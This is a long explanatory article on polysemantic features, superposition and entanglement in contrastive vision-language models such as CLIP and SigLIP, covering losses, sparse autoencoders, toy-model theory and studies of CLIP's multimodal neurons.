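# Polysemanticity and feature entanglement in contrastive vision-language models

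## What is a polysemantic feature in a vision-language model?

A contrastive vision-language model is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that turn their inputs into vectors in a shared space. The vectors for a photo and a sentence describing it point in similar directions. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. SigLIP, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, uses a different training loss. Larger systems such as LLaVA, a chatbot that accepts pictures, use CLIP's image network to process images.

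A part of a vision-language model is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts, such as cellphones and rulers, and monosemantic if it responds to only one, such as dogs. Researchers hope to find monosemantic parts but often find polysemantic ones. Whether a given part is polysemantic depends on what researchers count as a part and on the method they use to examine it.

### How CLIP learns

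Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs (32,768 in their case). The image encoder and a linear projection turn image $i$ into a vector $x_i$ of length one, and the text encoder does the same for caption $i$, giving $y_i$. Because both vectors have length one, their dot product is their cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1. The batch therefore yields an $N \times N$ table of similarities, with the real pairs on the diagonal, and training minimises

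$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_i\cdot y_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_j\cdot y_i/\tau}}\right).$$

The left fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for image $i$, out of all captions in the batch. The right fraction is the probability that it assigns to the right image for caption $i$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities, and its inverse is the logit scale. CLIP learns the temperature along with its other parameters. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that it starts at 0.07 and ends at 0.01.

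Here is a batch of three, with invented similarities:

| | "a dog" | "a wolf" | "a teapot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| photo of a dog | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| photo of a wolf | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| photo of a teapot | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

At $\tau = 0.01$, the scores for the dog photo are 30, 27 and 20, and the right caption gets a probability of 0.95. At the starting temperature of 0.07, that probability is only 0.53. The loss for the whole table at $\tau = 0.01$ is about 0.015, and over 99% of it comes from the dog and the wolf. Training therefore mainly adjusts the pairs that the model still confuses, since the teapot is already far from everything else and contributes almost nothing to the loss.

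The loss depends on the vectors only through their dot products. Applying the same rotation to all the image and text vectors leaves every dot product unchanged, so the loss doesn't change either. The loss therefore doesn't favor representing "dog" along any particular coordinate of the shared space.

SigLIP changes the comparison. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, treat each cell of the table as a separate yes-or-no question:

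$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SigLIP}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-m_{ij}(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)}},$$

where $m_{ij}$ is 1 for a real pair and −1 for any other, $t$ is the logit scale and $b$ is a learned bias. The bias starts at −10 because almost every cell is a "no". (Their printed formula has the opposite sign on $b$, but their pseudocode matches the form above, and only that form fits the starting value.) This loss also depends on dot products alone, so the point about rotation holds for SigLIP too.

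A trained model can classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. One writes a sentence for each class, typically "A photo of a {label}.", encodes the sentences, and picks the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image vector. The text vectors then act as the weights of a linear classifier. Radford and colleagues found that some labels were ambiguous. For example, ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photos, has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds. This is polysemy of a word, which is different from polysemanticity of a feature, although a model could have both.

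Image vectors and text vectors form two separate clouds in the shared space, and the distance between the clouds is called the modality gap. Liang and colleagues measured a distance of 0.82 between the two centres in CLIP, where the vectors lie on a sphere of radius one. *BiCLIP* (2026), a paper on adapting these models to new domains, notes the same gap in SigLIP. Classification still works because it ranks texts against each other by their similarity to a given image, so an offset common to all the texts largely cancels.

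Researchers dispute the cause of the gap. Liang and colleagues attribute it to the random starting weights, which put each encoder's outputs in its own narrow cone, and to a loss that then preserves the separation. Later experiments suggest that the starting weights aren't essential. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) reports that a gap emerges even when training starts without one, and that only a few embedding dimensions drive it. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) gave two encoders identical weights and fed both handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, the two sets of vectors overlapped at the start but separated immediately. They attribute this to the denominators in the loss, which shrink when the two sets move apart, whatever the images show.

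### Neurons, directions and latents

The word "feature" covers at least three different objects in this literature.

A neuron is one coordinate of the vector that a layer produces. In the transformer version of CLIP, the image encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. It adds a class token (CLS) for the whole image and passes all the tokens through a stack of layers. Every layer has neurons, and so does the final embedding if we count its coordinates as neurons.

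A direction is any vector $v$ of length one in the same space as the activation vector $h$. The dot product $v \cdot h$ gives the component of $h$ along that direction. A neuron is the special case in which $v$ lies along a coordinate axis. The text vector for "a photo of a dog" is also a direction, in the final embedding space.

A latent is one unit of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network trained on the activations of an already trained model. Each latent has an activation on each input and a decoder direction in the model's activation space. The terminology can be confusing because *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) also calls latents "neurons", so when it compares SAE neurons with original neurons, it is comparing latents with the model's own neurons.

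### The sparse autoencoder

The autoencoder rewrites an activation vector $h$ with $d$ coordinates as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, the dictionary. In the standard form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out for language models, and that work on CLIP has taken over with small variations in the biases, it computes

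$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ produces one number per latent, and the sparsifying step $\sigma$ sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder then sums the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, each weighted by its latent's activation, to give the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. These columns are the decoder directions. Researchers commonly fix their length at one and treat each as the direction of a feature, as in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

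With a ReLU as the sparsifying step, negative numbers become zero and the training loss is

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

The penalty on the sum of activations pushes latents towards zero, so it shrinks even the activations of latents that should be active. TopK avoids this by keeping the $k$ largest values and setting the rest to zero, so it needs only the reconstruction error as its loss. The number of active latents, L0, is then $k$, or fewer if some of the kept values are not positive. A variant from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ inputs, so a crowded scene can use more latents than a plain one.

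The number of latents is usually a multiple of $d$. For CLIP, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* tries multiples from 1 to 64, with $k = 20$. The number actually in use can be smaller, since many latents may stop activating altogether during training. On language models, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents stopped activating without countermeasures, and 7% did in their largest autoencoder with them.

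This method has two limits. First, the reconstruction is never exact. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) put whatever the dictionary misses into an explicit error term. Second, the loss falls when a few directions reconstruct the activation well, whether or not a person could name those directions. Gao and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading its latents throughout the space, but it would have no structure worth studying.

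### Three kinds of mixing

To say precisely what mixes with what, suppose that the model's activation is a weighted sum of concept directions, $h = \sum_i f_i w_i + \xi$. Here $f_i$ is how strongly concept $i$ is present, $w_i$ is its direction and $\xi$ is whatever fits no concept. This is the linear representation hypothesis. It is an assumption, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) doubts that directions stay valid throughout a nonlinear network. If one grants it, a reading along any direction $v$ splits into three parts, as Shi, Li and colleagues show in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026):

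$$v \cdot h = (v\cdot w_i)\,f_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(v \cdot w_j)\,f_j + v\cdot\xi.$$

The first term is the signal for concept $i$. The sum is interference, the false signal from other concepts whose directions overlap with $v$.

Now take a layer with two neurons and a model that has to store two concepts, cellphone and ruler. It could give each concept a neuron of its own. It could also turn that arrangement by 45 degrees, with cellphone along (0.71, 0.71) and ruler along (−0.71, 0.71):

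| | neuron 1 | neuron 2 | cellphone direction | ruler direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| photo of a cellphone | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| photo of a ruler | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |

Neuron 2 responds equally to both photos, so it is polysemantic by any definition. But the two concept directions are at right angles, so each can be read without interference from the other, and the model has lost no information. Shi and colleagues use this rotation to show that polysemantic neurons can result from the coordinate system alone. Rotating the shared space in this way does not change the contrastive loss.

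With a third concept, parrot, the directions can no longer all be at right angles in two dimensions. The best arrangement spaces them 120 degrees apart, say with cellphone along (1, 0), ruler along (−0.5, 0.87) and parrot along (−0.5, −0.87). A photo of a ruler then gives −0.5 on the cellphone direction. A ReLU sets this false signal to zero, so the readings for a photo with only one concept are still correct. But a photo with a cellphone and a ruler gives 0.5 for each instead of 1, and a photo with all three at equal strength gives zero for each, the same as a photo with none of them.

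Superposition means storing more concepts than there are dimensions, along overlapping directions. Shi and colleagues also require that one decoder can recover every concept to a stated accuracy. Without this requirement, a model that had garbled its concepts would also count as having superposition. Their formal definition can also apply to a few overlapping concepts in a space with many dimensions, so they separately count the recoverable concepts per dimension.

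Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence of superposition, though they are often taken as the sign of it. Their apparent absence is also weak evidence against it. In the example, the rotated pair has a polysemantic neuron but no superposition. The three crowded concepts are in superposition, but neuron 1 is positive only for cellphones and neuron 2 only for rulers, so each would seem to represent one concept if we looked only at the images that activate it most. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which studied superposition in tiny networks, notes that polysemantic and cleanly interpretable neurons often occur side by side in real layers.

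Entanglement means that one concept cannot be read or changed without affecting the reading of another. Whether two concepts are entangled depends on the feature one uses. In the rotated pair, raising neuron 2 by 1 raises the readings for cellphone and ruler by 0.71 each, while adding the cellphone direction does not change the ruler reading. Among the three crowded concepts, adding the cellphone direction lowers the other two readings by 0.5, so the directions themselves are entangled. Entanglement can also occur without crowding. Dogs and wolves look alike, so their directions may well overlap even in a space with hundreds of dimensions to spare.

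Some papers use "polysemantic" in a weaker sense. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) calls a whole embedding polysemantic because it encodes several concepts in a single vector. Any useful embedding of a dog on a beach does that, even if every concept has its own neuron, so polysemanticity in this sense gives no reason to expect that any particular neuron, direction or latent represents more than one concept.

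### Mixed in the model, or mixed by the dictionary

Suppose an autoencoder trained on the activations of one CLIP layer has a latent that responds to both cellphones and rulers. CLIP may store both along the same direction, in which case no method that reads only this layer can separate them. Or CLIP may store them separately, and the autoencoder may have merged them.

A dictionary can merge two concepts that the model keeps distinct, even when training works as intended. Suppose the model stores "cellphone" and "ruler" as directions 60 degrees apart, the two concepts occur equally often and never together, and the dictionary has only one latent for both. A decoder direction along "cellphone" leaves a mean squared error of 0.375, while a direction halfway between the two leaves 0.25. Training therefore settles on the halfway direction, and the latent fires for both concepts. Lee and colleagues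 prove more generally that an autoencoder with fewer latents than there are directions collapses distinct directions into one. Since dead latents reduce the effective number, this can happen even in dictionaries whose total number of latents looks large enough.

The dictionary can also make the opposite error and split something the model represents as one feature. It may divide a single concept among several narrow latents (feature splitting), or a general latent may fail to activate on cases that a more specific latent covers (feature absorption). The dictionary may also use separate latents for the same concept in images and text (the modality split), though Lee and colleagues attribute much of this to differences between image and text directions in the model itself.

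Latents are less polysemantic than neurons on average. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, the best latents scored much higher on monosemanticity than the best neurons, even when the autoencoder was no wider than the layer it read. This fits the example of the rotated pair, in which a better choice of directions undoes the mixing without adding more directions, although the sparsifying step probably accounts for part of the gain. When a latent is still mixed, it is unclear whether the mixing comes from the model or the autoencoder. The model's own concept directions are unknown, so the autoencoder's dictionary can't be checked against them directly. A mixture that disappears in a wider dictionary probably came from the narrower one. If it persists, the model is the more likely source, but a wider dictionary trained on the same images can repeat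 the same mistake.

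## Why do concepts come to share features?

When the model itself mixes two concepts, the usual explanation is that photos and captions contain more concepts than the layer has dimensions. Concepts can also come to share a feature because of chance in the starting weights, or because they tend to occur together. Contrastive training adds other causes, and most of the evidence from CLIP concerns these.

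### More concepts than dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained networks small enough to inspect completely. The input is a list $f$ of $n$ concept strengths, each of which is zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ compresses the list into $m$ hidden numbers, and the same matrix, transposed, tries to recover it:

$$h = Wf, \qquad \hat{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

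Training minimises the squared error between $f$ and $\hat{f}$, weighted by each concept's importance. Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction $w_i$ of concept $i$, so we can see how the network stored each concept by looking at the columns of $W$.

"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a small network with two hidden dimensions, trained to reconstruct five concepts of differing importance. When the concepts were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

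Sharing dimensions works better than dropping a concept when concepts are rare, because sharing causes errors only when concepts appear together. In the earlier example, cellphone, ruler and parrot are 120 degrees apart in a plane, with a cosine of −0.5 between any two. The ReLU readings are right for one concept but too low when two or three appear together. If each concept appears in a fraction $p$ of photos, independently and always at strength 1, this arrangement has a mean squared error of $1.5p^2(1+p)$. The alternative is to give cellphone and ruler a dimension each and guess the average for parrot, which is wrong whenever a parrot appears and has an error of $p(1-p)$. If each concept appears in 1% of photos, sharing gives an error of 0.00015 and dropping parrot gives 0.0099. If each appears in half of all photos, sharing is worse, at 0.56 against 0.25. The two options tie when each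 concept appears in one photo in three.

Sharing helps only because the ReLU removes the false signals that a single concept produces. Elhage and colleagues found that the same network without a ReLU never stored more concepts than it had dimensions.

### How much of a dimension does each concept get?

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure the room that a concept takes up by its capacity:

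$$C_i = \frac{(w_i\cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2}.$$

The numerator of a concept's capacity depends only on the length of the concept's own direction. The denominator adds to the numerator the squared overlaps with every other concept's direction. Capacity is 1 for a concept at right angles to all others and 0 for a dropped concept, and the capacities of all concepts can't sum to more than the number of dimensions.

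For the three concepts at 120 degrees, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is $1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5$. Each concept therefore has a capacity of 2/3, and the three together use both available dimensions. Two concepts in opposite directions have a capacity of 1/2 each, and the five in a pentagon have 2/5 each.

Training has to divide this limited capacity among concepts. Scherlis and colleagues show that, at the optimum, giving slightly more capacity to any concept that shares a dimension would reduce the loss by the same amount. A concept gets a full dimension if, even then, slightly more capacity would reduce the loss by more than that. It gets no capacity if even the first bit would reduce the loss by less.

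They solved this exactly for a small network whose task is to output a weighted sum of squared concept strengths. Whether concepts share dimensions in this network depends on the kurtosis $k$ of the strengths, a measure of how much of their variation comes from rare, large values. If a concept is present in a fraction $p$ of inputs, at a fixed size and with either sign, the kurtosis is $1/p$. Sharing requires $k$ to be above 3, so the concept must be present less than a third of the time. This threshold matches the one for the three concepts above, though the data and the task differ. Concepts share dimensions if their importance lies between $2\lambda/(k-1)$ and $\lambda$, for some level $\lambda$. The top of that range is 4.5 times the bottom for concepts present 10% of the time, and almost 50 times the bottom for concepts present 1% of the time.

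When a network has two dimensions for three concepts (cellphone, ruler and parrot), and each concept is present 1% of the time, the formula gives each one 2/3 of a dimension if all are equally important. If cellphone matters about twice as much as the others, it gets its own dimension, and ruler and parrot share the second. If it matters less than about 2% as much as the others, the network doesn't represent it.

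Most things a person could name appear in far fewer than 1% of web photos, so this theory predicts that many concepts will share dimensions. It also predicts that some will be missing altogether, which can happen even when all concepts are equally important. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies this case in the ReLU network and describes a partial regime in which some directions overlap while others have shrunk to almost nothing. Overlap in a layer therefore doesn't imply that the layer represents every concept.

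### How much overlap does geometry require?

Real layers have hundreds of dimensions, which makes a large difference. For $n$ directions of length one in $m$ dimensions, the Welch bound gives the smallest possible value for the largest overlap:

$$\max_{i\neq j}|w_i\cdot w_j| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}.$$

The shared space of the smaller transformer versions of CLIP has 512 dimensions. With 4,096 directions, or eight per dimension, the largest overlap between any two must be at least about 0.041. If some arrangement reaches this bound, the space could hold thousands of extra concepts with a false signal of about 4% between any two. Directions chosen at random have a typical overlap of 0.044, but their largest overlap is about 0.23.

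Small overlaps add up, however. With eight concepts per dimension, the average capacity can't exceed 1/8, and each direction's squared overlaps with all the others sum to at least 7 on average. Suppose every overlap is 0.041 and 20 other concepts are present at full strength. Their false signals typically add up to 0.18 if the signs are random, but to about 0.8 if the signs are all the same, which is nearly as much as the signal from a concept that is present. The number of concepts that fit therefore depends mainly on how many appear at once.

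How well concepts can share dimensions also depends on how one reads them. Shi and colleagues calculate that if two rare concepts share one dimension in opposite directions, a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly, while the best linear readout explains exactly half of the variance of each, however rare they are. A poor linear readout is thus weak evidence that a layer lacks a concept. More generally, they report that for one fixed linear readout to work on every combination of up to $k$ present concepts, the number of dimensions has to grow almost as fast as $k^2$. For a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of each input, it has to grow only in proportion to $k$, apart from a logarithmic factor.

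CLIP's final embedding may store many concepts in superposition even though zero-shot classification uses a linear readout, with one dot product per class. CLIP doesn't have to reconstruct the strength of any concept. It only has to score the right caption above the others, and the exponential in its loss acts a little like the ReLU in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. At a temperature of 0.01, a caption whose similarity is 0.2 below that of the right one gets about two billionths of its weight, so a few hundredths of interference on that caption has almost no effect on the loss. This is only an analogy, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

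### Sharing without a shortage

Polysemantic neurons can also appear in a layer that has enough neurons to give each concept its own. Lecomte and colleagues studied this case in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2023). As Shi and colleagues summarise the mechanism, random initial weights can favour the same neuron for several concepts. A sparsity penalty or noise can then preserve this overlap during training. Researchers call this incidental polysemanticity.

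Some concepts are likely to share a neuron by chance, just as some people in a large enough group are likely to share a birthday. If 100 concepts were each assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs would share a neuron on average, and the chance of no sharing would be below 1%. Doubling the number of neurons would only halve the expected number of shared pairs, so widening a layer may not eliminate its polysemantic neurons.

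Incidental collisions require something that sets individual neurons apart from other directions, such as a penalty on the number of active neurons. Inside CLIP's layers, the nonlinear function applied to each neuron separately could do this. CLIP's final embedding has no such function, so I don't expect incidental collisions to explain much about its coordinates.

Concepts may also overlap because they occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained their networks on pairs of concepts that always appeared together. With two such pairs in two dimensions, the members of each pair were at right angles. Three pairs could not all fit that way, and the members of each pair were side by side. When the pairs were present less than about 5% of the time, the network kept all six concepts distinct. At 25% to 50%, it merged each pair into a single direction, the sum of the two. Concepts that never appeared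 together took up opposite directions.

If real models behave like this, concepts that share a dimension in opposite directions will tend to be ones that rarely appear in the same picture, and these are often unrelated. Merging is a more serious problem for interpretability, because no dictionary can separate "dog" from "leash" if the model has stored only their sum.

Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied cases in which correlated concepts help to reconstruct each other. According to Shi and colleagues, their networks formed clusters and circles of directions when dimensions were scarce or when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. For example, suppose dog and leash always appear together at strength 1, and their directions have squared length $\ell^2$ and a cosine of 0.5. The reading for each concept is then $1.5\,\ell^2$,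 so a squared length of 0.67 gives the correct reading of 1, whereas directions at right angles need a squared length of 1. Weight decay therefore favors the overlapping pair. However, a dog without a leash then produces a reading of only 0.67 for dog and a false reading of 0.33 for leash.

The same overlap can be harmless, helpful or harmful, depending on how often and how strongly the two concepts occur together. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) try to capture this with a measure they call effective interference.

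### The coordinates of a contrastive embedding

Rotating all the image and text vectors together leaves the contrastive loss unchanged. The last step of each CLIP encoder before the vectors are scaled to length one is a linear projection, so multiplying both projection matrices of a trained model by the same rotation produces another CLIP with the same loss but different coordinates.

Suppose a CLIP model had one coordinate for each concept. Randomly rotating its embedding space would give an equally good model in which each coordinate contained a little of every concept, with a concept's typical value on a coordinate being 0.044. Almost none of the equally good versions have coordinates that match concepts, so we should expect a coordinate in the final embedding to be polysemantic by default, with or without superposition. For this reason, Scherlis and colleagues list rotation as a separate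 cause of polysemanticity and leave it out of their analysis.

The argument concerns only the loss, so training could still favor some coordinates over others. Radford and colleagues used the optimiser Adam, which scales its steps separately for each weight and so treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. Trained coordinates do differ, and *Two Effects, One Trigger* reported that a few of them account for the modality gap. The argument also doesn't apply to neurons that pass through a nonlinear function one at a time, because rotating them first would change the output. A constraint on the embedding can also remove the freedom to rotate. For example, most rotations would violate a rule that all coordinates must be non-negative.

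### Easy features and hard ones

The toy networks have to recover every concept in their input. A contrastive model only has to match images with captions, and it can often do so using a small part of what they contain. Picking one caption out of the 32,768 in CLIP's batches takes 15 bits of information. If the model used 25 independent yes-or-no properties, each true of half the image-caption pairs, only about one pair in a thousand would match another pair in the batch on all 25. Adding more properties could then do little to reduce the loss.

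The gradient of the loss leads to the same conclusion. Let $s_{ii}$ be the similarity of image $i$ to its own caption and $p_i$ the probability that the model gives to that caption. For the half of the CLIP loss that picks captions for images,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_{ii}} \;\propto\; -\frac{1-p_i}{\tau}.$$

Suppose the model has learned to recognise scenes, and this alone scores the right caption 0.15 above every other caption in the batch. At a temperature of 0.01, $1-p_i$ is then about 0.01. If the lead grows to 0.20, $1-p_i$ falls to about 0.00007, so the pressure to learn anything else from that image drops by a factor of about 150. SigLIP has a similar effect, since an image-caption pair contributes almost no gradient once the model classifies it correctly with high confidence.

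In feature suppression, the model learns an easy way to tell pairs apart and, as a result, learns other features poorly or not at all. Suppression differs from the capacity problem because a concept can be missing even when the space has room for it.

Chen, Luo and Li (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, demonstrated suppression in image-only contrastive models. They pasted handwritten digits onto photos, so that a model could match two versions of a photo by the digits alone. The more distinct digits they used, the worse the model's features became at identifying what the original photos showed. In other experiments, a few bits of easily learned shared information were enough to stop a model from learning other features. Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, explain suppression theoretically, with gradient descent's bias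 towards simple solutions as a key factor. They propose a larger embedding as one remedy, so capacity may play some part in suppression after all.

Bleeker and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test for vision-language models in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*. They added a matching identifier to each image and its caption, and either trained a model from scratch or fine-tuned CLIP. The models mainly learned the identifier. This shows that a planted shortcut can suppress other features in a model of CLIP's size. It doesn't show how much suppression occurred when OpenAI trained CLIP on ordinary web data, where easy features match images to captions less reliably. A batch of 32,768 captions probably contains several about dogs on beaches, and the model has to learn finer features to tell them apart.

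CLIP seems to have learned word order and grammar poorly. Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *No Hard Negatives Required*, argue that captions are usually so detailed that a bag of words (the words without their order) is enough to find the right image in a batch. "A red couch and a blue table" and "a blue couch and a red table" contain the same words, but a batch will rarely include both, so training does little to make the model represent which color goes with which object. As an example, they cite an experiment by Tang and colleagues in which CLIP matched a picture of an eggplant and a lemon to "a purple lemon" rather than "a yellow lemon".

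A common remedy is to add such near misses to the training data. Pham and colleagues report that this helps with the kinds of near misses used in training but often fails on others, which suggests that models learn the pattern of the edits rather than how words combine.

### Several objects in one vector

Contrastive models also compress a whole image into a single vector. Pham and colleagues argue that this pooling step mixes nouns and adjectives from different parts of an image or caption and loses the links between them. They fine-tuned SigLIP to match images with short phrases such as "a red couch", and to gather the image information relevant to each phrase before pooling. Their model did better on tests of how words combine, which supports their explanation. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell modestly. They suggest this is partly because focusing on the most salient object helps on ImageNet,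 while their training emphasizes the whole scene.

Adding one object to an image can lower this vector's similarity to another object's direction, even if the two directions are at right angles, because the vector always has length one. If an image contains only a dog, its similarity to the dog direction could be 1. If it contains a dog and a cat at equal strength, each similarity is 0.71, and with four equal objects each is 0.5. If the encoder represents the dog twice as strongly as the cat, the similarities are 0.89 for the dog and 0.45 for the cat. This scaling doesn't change which captions rank highest for a given photo. But a search for cats will rank a photo of both animals below one that shows only a cat, so search rankings depend on how strongly the encoder represents each object.

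Abbasi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP Under the Microscope*, tested which objects CLIP's embeddings represent most strongly when an image or caption contains several. They controlled the sizes of the objects in the images and the order in which the captions named them. They then trained classifiers to detect each object from the embedding, and also checked which single object's embedding was closest to that of the whole image or caption. In several versions of CLIP, the image embedding represented larger objects more strongly, and the text embedding did the same for objects mentioned first. Changing the object sizes or the word order also made the models considerably worse at matching images to captions.

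They trace both biases to training, partly because captions in LAION, a public collection of web images and texts, tend to name larger objects earlier. If so, a text encoder that emphasises the first object and an image encoder that emphasises the largest one will agree more often than chance, and the contrastive loss rewards that agreement. These results concern whole embeddings, so they show that one object can make another harder to detect from an embedding, but not whether the two share a feature.

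### Which causes operate in CLIP?

The causes differ a good deal in how well researchers have tested them on models of CLIP's size:

| Cause | Toy models and theory | CLIP-scale models |
|---|---|---|
| more concepts than dimensions | demonstrated | plausible, but not isolated from other causes |
| chance in the starting weights | demonstrated | not isolated |
| concepts that occur together | demonstrated | not isolated |
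| freedom to rotate the embedding | follows from the loss | applies to the final embedding, though the optimiser may weaken it |
| suppression by easy features | demonstrated | demonstrated with planted shortcuts |
| competition between objects | follows in part from fixed vector length | measured directly |

Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much the different causes of polysemanticity contribute in a trained model. The evidence they review for capacity pressure outside toy models is indirect. One toy model predicts that loss is inversely proportional to network width, an exponent of 1. Liu and colleagues (2025) fitted this relationship to language models and found an exponent of 0.91. But they treated each word fragment as a concept and examined only the part of the network that outputs words.

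Kong and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence by splitting neurons into several sparser ones while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. This reduced polysemanticity and improved accuracy on logic tasks, and it also improved classifiers that take CLIP embeddings as input. However, they added neurons only to the classifiers and left CLIP unchanged. A more direct test would be to train CLIP models with different embedding widths on the same data. If the shortage of dimensions is the main cause, concept directions should overlap less in the wider models, though individual coordinates could remain just as polysemantic.

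## What do CLIP's own neurons respond to?

Researchers can study CLIP's own neurons without an autoencoder, so when one of these neurons responds to several concepts, an autoencoder's dictionary can't be the cause. The first detailed study of these neurons appeared in March 2021, two months after OpenAI announced CLIP, and relied mostly on people looking at images. Newer methods trace a neuron's effect through the rest of the network and describe it in words.

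### Looking at neurons one by one

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a ResNet, a convolutional network, rather than a transformer. They focused on the last convolutional layer, which has 2,560 neurons in the model they studied most. For each neuron, they collected the dataset images that activated it most strongly. They also rendered English words as images and noted which had the strongest effect. Finally, they used feature visualization, in which an algorithm adjusts an image step by step to maximize the neuron's activation.

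Many neurons responded to a concept whether it appeared as a photograph, a drawing or a written word. One responded to photos of spiders, photos of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, and the word "spider". Another responded to the color yellow and to the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". Goh and colleagues call such neurons multimodal. These neurons are all in the image encoder, so they respond to words that appear in images.

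The researchers found a Donald Trump neuron in every CLIP model they checked. They hand-labelled about 650 images covering the neuron's full range of activation. Of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% were related to Trump. Pictures of people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence, activated the neuron more weakly.

CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with combinations of neurons rather than a dedicated neuron for each person. It represents emotions in a similar way, with "bored" corresponding roughly to a "relaxed" neuron plus a "grumpy" one. OpenAI's summary of the study, *multimodal neurons*, describes a harder case. CLIP can often tell that a photo shows San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron, and the concept didn't break down neatly into neurons for ideas like "California" and "city". They suspect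 that CLIP stores it as a direction or as something more complicated.

Models also differ in which concepts have their own neuron. Every model had an Australia neuron, but some had no UK neuron, and a Europe neuron seemed to cover the UK instead. The general United States neuron usually didn't activate for the names of American cities, which activated narrower neurons such as one for the West Coast. This resembles feature absorption, except that it happened in the model's own neurons.

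### Which neurons are mixed?

In a sample of 50 neurons, Goh and colleagues judged 76% to be interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% not yet interpretable. Because the sample is so small, the true share of polysemantic neurons could be from about 7% to 29%. The estimate also depends on which concepts the inspectors regarded as related. A neuron that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$" seems to represent money. Another responds to words such as "terrorism" and "attack", and also to "Islam" and "Muslim". One could call that neuron polysemantic, or say that CLIP learned a single prejudiced association from the web.

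Other neurons respond to several concepts whose names look alike. One responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues call these neurons conjoined because each neuron's concepts overlap superficially in one respect, but the neuron responds to each concept beyond that overlap. They haven't ruled out coincidence, but the overlap may be left over from early in training, when the model couldn't yet tell the words apart, or it may help the model pack more concepts into the layer.

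They also had the impression that neurons were easier to interpret than random directions. This is plausible because a ReLU acts on each neuron in this layer separately, so the layer can't be rotated freely as the final embedding can.

Because the same neurons respond to pictures and to written words, a word can change how CLIP classifies a photo. Goh and colleagues wrote "trash" in several places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photos, and a classifier built on CLIP's features labelled 95% of them as waste containers. When they wrote dollar signs instead, it labelled 36% as piggy banks. They found both attacks by looking for neurons sensitive to text. The results don't show how much any single neuron contributes, since a written word changes many neurons at once.

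### Attention heads

Each layer in the transformer version of CLIP has attention heads, which copy information from one token to another, and a small network called an MLP, which then processes each token separately. Both add their output to the token's vector. Apart from a normalisation step, the image embedding is therefore a sum of vectors from every layer, and researchers can compare each of these vectors with text. In the rest of this section, "neurons" means the MLP's hidden units unless stated otherwise.

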